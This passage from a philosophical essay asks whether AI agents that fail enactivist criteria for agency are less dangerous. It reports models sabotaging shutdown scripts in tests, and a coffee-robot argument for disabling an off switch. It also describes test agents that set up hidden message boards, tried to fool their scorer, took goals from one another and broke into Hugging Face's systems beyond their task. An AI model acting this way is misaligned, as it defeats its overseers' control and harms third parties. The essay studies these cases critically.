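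But the critic has a point about one step in their argument. A robot vacuum cleaner fits their starting description of a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm, because we can distinguish it from its surroundings, it drives itself around, and it is supposed to pick up dirt. It stops qualifying only when they replace "a distinguishable system" with "a system that distinguishes itself" and "a norm" with "a norm that the system generates". Many people would reject those additions, including Franklin and Graesser, who count an agenda built in by a designer as the system's own.

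Barandiaran and colleagues defend the added requirement of individuality with the regress argument. For the added requirement about norms, they argue that a naturalistic account has to explain norms by the nature of the agent and not by an observer's judgement. This is reasonable if we want to explain how norms first arose, since somebody must have had goals before anyone could design a vacuum cleaner. But it doesn't follow that a system that gets its goals from others isn't an agent. The additions pick out a real category, agents that don't depend on other agents for their identity or goals, but reserving the word "agent" for that category is a choice.

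Soto and Sonnenschein are more open to the charge of stipulating agency. They say that the agency machines seem to express has an external origin and reflects the agency of the humans who made them. If an external origin is enough to disqualify a machine, nothing it does could show that it is an agent, and the claim is a stipulation. Their arguments from materials and history are meant to provide other grounds, but they don't rule out a self-maintaining machine.

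If agency required norms to come entirely from inside the agent, most human action wouldn't qualify either. McGann argues that norms belong to whole situations. For example, what counts as a good cut for a tailor depends on the fabric, the customs of her trade and next season's fashions. McGann also cites the psychologist Roger Barker, who found that he could predict some of what children did better from where they were, such as a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game, than from what he knew about each child.

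Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing an individual to adopt an outside norm, as long as success or failure then affects the individual. A tailor who cuts badly may lose her reputation and her customers. This answer is sensible, but it makes having something at stake more important than where the norm came from. We could then not rule out a machine as an agent merely because engineers gave it its goals.

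McGann takes a position between realism and stipulation. Observers with different interests can describe the same behaviour differently, but he thinks the norms in the situation limit which descriptions make sense. We could describe a tailor at work as earning a living or as following a fashion, but not as playing basketball.

### Life-mind continuity

Another reason many enactivists start with the cell is life-mind continuity, the thesis that mind, or agency, shares the basic organization of life. On this view, a bacterium looking for sugar and a person looking for a job are both self-maintaining systems for which some outcomes are better than others. If the thesis is true, the bacterium is a good paradigm because it is the simplest member of a group that includes us.

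Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) say in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that "there is no life without agency". They count even an organism's basic life processes as a level of agency, so the claim is close to true by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues make a more informative claim because they also require an agent to regulate its interactions.

The three conditions don't depend on the whole thesis. A bacterium could meet them and be an agent even if human thought worked on entirely different principles. But we could then learn little about minds from the conditions, and we couldn't infer from them that a thinking machine needed closure.

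The extension to habits does depend on part of the thesis. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency requires a form of organization analogous to that of metabolism, whether or not the system is alive. The extension therefore holds only if the violinist's practice, hearing and rehearsals sustain one another in the same sense as the reactions in a cell do. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because almost any two processes look alike in a sufficiently abstract diagram. It would be easier to test if closure let researchers predict how a network of habits breaks down, and not just describe the breakdown afterwards.

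### Does biology need the concept?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, doubt that we have reason to use the concept of agency even for organisms. They find no empirical evidence that an "agency perspective" could advance experimental research. They think feedback mechanisms, which evolved through natural selection and work at several scales, better explain the same phenomena. They are replying partly to people who claim that mechanisms can't explain agency. Barandiaran and colleagues don't claim this, since their definition describes the kind of mechanism they think produces agency.

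The objection about testability affects them more directly. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball quotes DiFrisco and Gawne as saying that goals must be linked to something detectable other than the outcomes of behaviour, or explanations that use them will be "circular and uninformative". If our only reason for saying that a bacterium's goal was sugar is that it swam to the sugar, we haven't explained why it swam there. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anyone can provide such a link without referring to natural selection.

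On the organizational account, what a cell needs depends on its metabolism, which a biologist can study without watching where the cell swims. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria left a food once they could no longer use it, as expected if the state of their metabolism guided their movement. But DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this result and argue that metabolic feedback fully explains it, so calling the bacterium an agent adds nothing.

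Ball replies that this is a category error, because agency is something to explain, not a rival explanation. Explaining that ice melts because heat overcomes the bonds between its molecules doesn't show that melting isn't real. Ball also points out that natural selection can explain why foxes chase hares but not why a particular hare turned left. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of settling the argument by "definitional fiat" when they limit agency to conscious deliberation.

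Ball is right that a phenomenon can be real even if a mechanism explains it. But the comparison with melting makes agency seem better defined than it is, because physicists agree about when ice has melted, whereas biologists don't agree about which systems are agents. Quanta Magazine reports that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could support a research programme. Henry Potter, who works on the subject with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, suggests starting with ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

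Explanations by goals also have practical advantages. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, say that they can be briefer than algorithmic explanations, need less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works. But explaining a chess program by its goals has the same advantages. For example, "It is protecting its queen" is much shorter than a list of the program's calculations. So these advantages don't favour a definition of agency based on closure over one that includes chess programs.

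Fulda raises a harder problem for the realist. He thinks a scientific account of agency has to show both where agency fits among physical causes and what goals explain that causes alone don't. In his view, the organizational account does only the first. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns whichever way the gazelle does. We can explain either turn by saying that the cheetah is trying to catch the gazelle. Chasing gazelles may also help to keep the cheetah alive, but we can't work out from that which way it would have turned.

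Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but all resist flowing, and physicists can study this resistance without tracking individual molecules. On this view, agency is likewise a pattern of behaviour that different mechanisms can produce, and closure of constraints explains how organisms produce it.

This makes agency real, but not the kind of thing the 2009 definition describes. If the pattern is what matters, a guided missile seems to have some agency, since it turns left whenever its target does. Fulda excludes missiles because their designers chose their goals. But the comparison with viscosity doesn't support that exclusion, because a fluid is viscous whether it came from a beehive or a factory.

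### Where to draw the line

Mitchell thinks all living organisms can act as causes in their own right, but he warns in Quanta against using definitions to sort things "in an all-or-none fashion". He doesn't think agency is an all-or-none phenomenon.

The 2009 definition uses "if and only if", which looks like what Mitchell warns against. Barandiaran and colleagues are more flexible than this suggests, since they say that normativity can be stronger or weaker and that a model can be used to explore parts of the definition without meeting all of it. Many of the artificial-life systems "partly" met a condition, which also suggests that agency comes in degrees.

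A concept with blurred edges can still describe a real difference rather than stipulate one. Day turns into night gradually, and we may have to decide exactly when to start saying "night", but the difference between noon and midnight doesn't depend on that decision. Similarly, closure, modulation and self-generated norms could be real properties that systems have to different degrees, even if the minimum needed for "agency" is partly a convention. López-Díaz and Gershenson raise that minimum by requiring anticipation.

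### Replacing one word with two

In 2011 David Chalmers described a test for whether a dispute is only about words. Both sides restate their claims without the disputed word, and we see whether they still disagree.

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) in effect offers two replacement terms. It calls AI systems "agentic" if their behaviour appears autonomous and goal-directed. It reserves "agential" for systems that are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably only organisms do.

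These definitions aren't neutral, because the word "impression" suggests that an agentic system doesn't really pursue anything, and Gardner and Baulin describe much of today's agentic AI as "a sophisticated facade". For a fair test, we can define "agentic" as able to pursue a goal flexibly, wherever the goal came from, and "agential" as meeting the 2009 definition.

| Dispute about "agents" | What both sides can say instead | What they may still disagree about |
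|---|---|---|
| Is a scaffold that looks after a code repository an agent? | It is agentic but not agential | Nothing, unless someone thinks it maintains itself |
| Is a protocell an agent if it pumps out ions only after they build up? | It is agential but doesn't anticipate | Very little |
| Are bacteria agents? | They are agential but don't deliberate | Whether a general theory of such systems would help biologists |
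| Would the desert factory be an agent? | It would be both agentic and agential | Whether it would lack any ability that organisms have |

Much of the argument about whether AI systems are "really" agents disappears this way. Engineers who call a scaffold an agent usually mean that it can carry out a task, which no enactivist has to deny. When enactivists say it isn't an agent, they mean that it doesn't keep itself in existence, and few engineers think it does.

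Whether being agential changes what a system can do remains a substantive question. Perhaps only agential systems can cope with situations nobody prepared them for, or perhaps a merely agentic system could do everything agential ones can. The two sides can disagree about this without using the word "agent", and they can test it with experiments.

The test also leaves some questions about value unresolved. If we replaced "norm" with "condition of survival", we could agree about every condition a cell needs to survive and still disagree about whether survival matters to the cell. We also can't settle by choice of words whether responsibility or moral standing should depend on being agentic, being agential or something else, such as consciousness.

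### What would favour the realist

If "agential" names a real kind, its members should share more than the properties in the definition. Every sample of pure gold has the same number of protons in each atom, but also the same density and melting point, which we can't work out from the word "gold". A realist about agency should likewise be able to predict properties that agents share beyond those in the definition.

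One test of the realist's view would compare two robots that do equally well on every familiar problem. The first has to maintain its own control machinery through its actions, while the second has a fixed target and machinery that somebody else maintains. If the realist is right, the first should do better when both suffer damage that no one had planned for. The neural network that could impair itself did adapt better when the labels in its data changed, which is slightly encouraging for the realist. But that network didn't meet the three conditions, so its success can't show that closure helps.

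A second prediction is that a map of how a system's processes depend on one another should reveal the limits of its survival before anyone has watched it behave. Beer and colleagues did this for a glider. Doing it for a bacterium would be much stronger evidence, because biologists could change the bacterium's surroundings and check whether it died under the predicted conditions. It would also answer the complaint that biologists just read norms into behaviour.

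The 2009 definition also implies that one form of organization produces all three conditions, so in nature they should usually occur together. If chemists found many networks that maintained themselves for long periods in changing surroundings but never regulated anything, that would be evidence against this claim. Existing artificial-life models don't test the claim well, because their builders supplied so many of the parts.

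The realist's position would be weaker if machines without closure could recover from unfamiliar damage and form new goals as well as organisms do. AI systems can already correct some of their own errors and complete tasks that take skilled people hours, so closure isn't necessary for those abilities. If it weren't necessary for recovering from damage or forming goals either, "agential" could still name a real kind, as "mammal" does, but belonging to that kind wouldn't explain why some systems act more flexibly than others.

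## Whether an AI that fails the criteria is less dangerous

Many warnings about AI describe a machine that turns on people to get something it wants. If only a self-maintaining system can want anything, those warnings may look confused. This suggests a reassuring argument:

1. The serious danger from AI is a machine that pursues ends of its own.
2. Only a system that maintains itself has ends of its own.
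3. AI systems don't maintain themselves.
4. So AI systems don't pose the serious danger.

The third step is true of today's trained AI systems, so the conclusion follows as long as "ends of its own" means the same thing in the first two steps.

### What biologists and enactivists have claimed

In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, the biologists Noble and Noble (2025) say that humanity faces "no real threat" from artificial intelligence as such. They compare it to books and databases, which are useful stores of knowledge and whose makers we can blame for mistakes. In their view, only agents bear responsibility, and AI as currently conceived isn't an agent.

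Noble and Noble base this on whether a system harnesses chance, as the immune system does, rather than on self-maintenance. When an unfamiliar germ arrives, immune cells mutate one small region of their antibody genes much faster than usual, which can produce antibodies that fit the germ well enough to be useful. Noble and Noble think organisms choose in a similar way, by producing options partly at random and comparing them with the problem. This makes a choice unpredictable even if it is easy to justify afterwards. They say that adding randomness to a program isn't enough, because people put it there, and because organisms harness chance at many levels, from the channels in a cell membrane to social life.

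A reasoning model that tries several solutions and keeps the one that passes a test does something similar at one level. Its developers supplied the procedure, but an immune cell doesn't invent its procedure either. The requirement of many levels probably excludes language models, but Noble and Noble don't explain why a system would need all those levels to do serious harm. They also end by calling artificial agency "a real threat to humanity" that needs careful regulation before anybody creates it, so their reassurance covers only AI that remains a tool.

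Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to become agents. They expect any "nefarious consequences" of AI to come from the people who design and use it, and they want regulation whether or not a machine ever becomes an agent. So they accept something like the second and third steps but reject the first.

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a language model's lack of agency may be "an intended safety feature". They think a system that created its own norms could still accept commands but would also be "open to revolt", which would make it both the most powerful and the most dangerous kind of assistant.

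The two biologists' essays first appeared in 2019, when AI systems could do very little without supervision. That may affect their claims about danger, but not their claims about the nature of agency.

### Staying switched on to finish a job

Something can be very dangerous without having ends. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, though Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents. But the virus couldn't foresee a vaccination campaign and work around it. The special fear about AI is that it might work around our attempts to stop it, and it may seem that only a machine with ends of its own would do so.

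In 2008, however, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay in operation and gain resources, because both make success more likely. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and can't do so if somebody switches it off.

Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of getting coffee if it stays on, but a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. It succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time if it leaves its off switch alone, and 90% of the time if it disables the switch first. A program that always picks the action most likely to get the coffee will therefore disable the switch, even if nothing is at stake for the robot.

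This works only if the program can foresee the shutdown, can prevent it, and loses nothing by doing so. If the designers count the job as a failure whenever the switch doesn't work, disabling the switch guarantees failure. But they would need a similar rule for everything else the robot shouldn't do while doing the job, and they could easily miss something.

Philosophers call this kind of self-preservation instrumental because it is a means to another goal. The robot has no reason to protect its switch once the coffee has arrived, and little reason before then if another robot could fetch the coffee just as well. A cell, by contrast, needs food regardless of what else it has done.

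### Models that sabotage a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would resist a shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could prevent this by altering the file that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100.

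Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the model had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and that the prompt didn't specify which mattered more. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared. Palisade later tested more models with explicit instructions not to interfere. Some still interfered, in up to 97% of runs, and the rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

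Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against a survival instinct in o3, because a biological need such as hunger doesn't go away when a request is phrased more clearly. But their explanation doesn't support the reassuring argument. It attributes the sabotage to the model's attempt to finish some maths problems, which would mean that a system could be hard to switch off without having any ends of its own. Also, people can give the clearer instruction only if they foresee the conflict.

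These were small tests in artificial settings, and the models could do little harm in them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls these systems agents, in the engineers' sense of the word. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

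According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

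The agents most involved were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the required answer by cheating. From what they had read about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

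METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their attempts to look up solutions. Both say that the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, and joined in anyway. One paused over whether to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously.

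The evidence has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't check the company's own report. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

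### Which conditions the agents met

The attack did nothing to maintain the agents or the computers they ran on.

The group is a slightly better candidate for an individual. The agents' messages kept the message board going, which in turn kept the agents working together. When OpenAI's repairs wiped an earlier board, agents soon set up another. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others, a little like worker bees serving a colony. But a colony produces its own workers, whereas OpenAI launched the agents, and activity on the board fell once many of their runs had ended.

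The agents also fail the normativity condition. They were trying to satisfy the scorer, a standard that people had set and the agents had misunderstood.

They did much better on interactional asymmetry. They changed what they could read, whom they could communicate with and which computers they could affect, and the attack depended on all of them. So for this kind of danger, the condition that scaffolds can meet matters more than the two they fail.

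The harm was modest compared with what people fear from AI. OpenAI says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data. The incident doesn't show that such agents could cause a catastrophe. But it also gives no reason to think that a lack of self-maintenance prevented one, since more capable agents given the same task might have done much more damage.

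### Two meanings of "own"

OpenAI says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also found that agents adopted goals from one another, one of four patterns of misbehaviour that it says led to the incident. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so in everyday language we could say they were pursuing their own ends. They were not doing so in the enactivists' stricter sense, because the attack served no need that came from maintaining themselves.

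The reassuring argument uses both senses. Its first step is plausible in the everyday sense, because a capable machine that pursues goals nobody gave it is worrying. Its second step is plausible only in the strict sense, because the agents are a counterexample in the everyday sense. But if we use the strict sense for both steps, we have no reason to believe the first, because a machine could do serious harm while pursuing an assigned goal.

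Instrumental self-preservation could also make the third step false. An agent that paid for its own servers would have begun to maintain itself, even if only to finish a very long task.

### Failures to expect when nothing is at stake

The criteria may still help to predict how AI systems go wrong. An animal that gets nothing for its efforts becomes hungry and tired, and usually gives up. The agents had no such limit and could work for days on an impossible task, while the consequences fell on OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this persistence a key cause of the incident, and says that the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Engineers therefore have to supply the limit themselves, perhaps by fixing a budget or accepting "this task is impossible" as an answer.

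A second prediction is that systems whose standards come from outside will cheat more. A cell that mistakes an indigestible molecule for sugar still starves, but training rewards a model that fools its scorer. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident, and that training reinforced it. The contrast with living things isn't perfect, because animals also learn from reward signals that can mislead them, as drug addiction shows. But addiction eventually harms the addict's body, whereas a model can keep working whether or not its answers were honest.

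An engineer who knew nothing about the biological tradition could make both predictions by thinking about how training works. But the criteria help explain why organisms have some protection against these failures.

### Who is responsible

Noble and Noble, like Soto and Sonnenschein, hold people responsible when a machine that isn't an agent causes harm. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) describe the usual view that a person who reminds us it is time to leave may deserve praise, but an alarm clock that does so is only a cause.

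Meeting the criteria for minimal agency wouldn't by itself make an AI responsible for the harm it causes. The cholera bacterium is an agent by the 2009 definition, but nobody blames it for an epidemic. A tiger is an agent too, but if it escapes from a zoo, we blame the keepers. Responsibility also requires abilities such as understanding what one is doing and responding to reasons against it. People might therefore still be responsible for what a machine does, even if it clearly met all three conditions.

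People were certainly at fault in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or its significance, and the tests resumed soon afterwards.

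This supports Soto and Sonnenschein, but their claim that such harm would be "totally attributable to human agency" oversimplifies, because several groups of people contributed to the attack and none of them chose it. ExploitGym's developers accidentally included impossible tasks, other people designed the training that rewarded cheating, and others restarted the tests. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

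Dividing the responsibility fairly requires finding out which decisions mattered most. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also test how the behaviour changed when parts of the training data were removed. So although the responsibility may lie entirely with people, the company under investigation holds most of the evidence about which people are responsible.

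### Machines that can't refuse

Barandiaran and Almendros warn against using the shortcomings of language models to dismiss the risks. Some critics argue that a language model is only a statistical processor, that the main danger comes from people who take it too seriously, and that the danger will fade once everyone recognizes the hype. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this disregards what the models can do. They describe the models as "(collective) intelligence without agency". The Hugging Face incident supports their warning, because the break-in was real even if the agents were only statistical processors.

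Barandiaran and Almendros also point out a danger that comes from machines having no ends of their own. Powerful people have always depended on others to carry out their orders, and those others could refuse. A government that wants lists of its opponents, for example, needs clerks to compile them, and some clerks will delay or warn the people on the list. Language models could do this work instead. Barandiaran and Almendros say this would remove people, with "their capacity for disobedience, resistance, and uprising", from the sources of power.

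Developers can train a model to refuse such work, but the few people who control the training can undo it. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that for about forty years a 14-year-old hacker could do much the same with a computer as a large corporation. But training and running the best AI systems now takes resources that very few organizations have. On this view, an obedient machine may be more dangerous than one with some independence, depending on who gives the orders.

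### Machines that feed and copy themselves

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) agrees that agency is the real danger but doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that intelligence alone doesn't motivate a system to do anything, and that evolution produced agency in bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced intelligence. He therefore worries about fairly stupid machines that gather their own energy and make their own replacements. In his view, they could spread like zebra mussels invading a lake, and engineers might create them well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

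To show how little intelligence a machine may need, he describes a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its limited vision and memory made the problem easier. He compares a self-reproducing version of such a robot to smallpox and zebra mussels. But smallpox is a virus, so that comparison illustrates the danger of copying better than the danger of agency.

Hossaini makes four main proposals:

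- Engineering standards should limit machines' ability to draw energy directly from their surroundings.
- Auditors should check the energy use of digital systems for signs of agency that nobody planned.
- Researchers should search the internet for unusual flows of energy and information, much as astronomers search for radio signals from aliens.
- Governments should prepare to contain such machines with methods from epidemiology.

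An advantage of the first proposal is that inspectors could measure whether a machine complied. It would apply to the automated desert factory, but it would also apply to a harmless solar-powered weather station and miss a program that paid a hosting company for its electricity. A better rule might cover any system that can obtain energy and replace its own parts without a person's approval.

Energy audits would have trouble finding a single program, because a server that uses 1 kilowatt accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. Unusual activity is a more promising sign. In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded one of the company's internal services until it stopped working. Staff repaired the security problem without understanding what the agents had been doing, but on July 19 an alert about unusual activity led investigators to them. Hossaini's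 kind of search could therefore detect dangerous systems that aren't agents in his sense, if somebody interprets the signs correctly.

The comparison with epidemics is useful because defenders don't need to know a machine's goals to contain it. Suppose each copy of a program makes a new copy every five days. If defenders need ten days to find and delete a copy, each copy makes two others first, and the program spreads. If they need four days, each copy makes 0.8 others on average, and the program dies out. The same calculation applies to an ordinary computer worm.

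Some researchers want to make machines vulnerable so that they will adapt better or care about what they do. If such a machine really maintained itself, it would still have a reason to resist shutdown after finishing its task, and clearer instructions wouldn't remove that reason. But if the machine needed people to supply its electricity or spare parts, they could control it by withholding these, at least until it could get them elsewhere. Limits on energy-seeking would help preserve that control.

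Self-maintenance isn't dangerous in itself, since yeast maintains itself too. The danger would come from combining it with the abilities that OpenAI's agents already had. A machine with both could harm people to meet its own needs, and it could still do harm while carrying out an assigned task.
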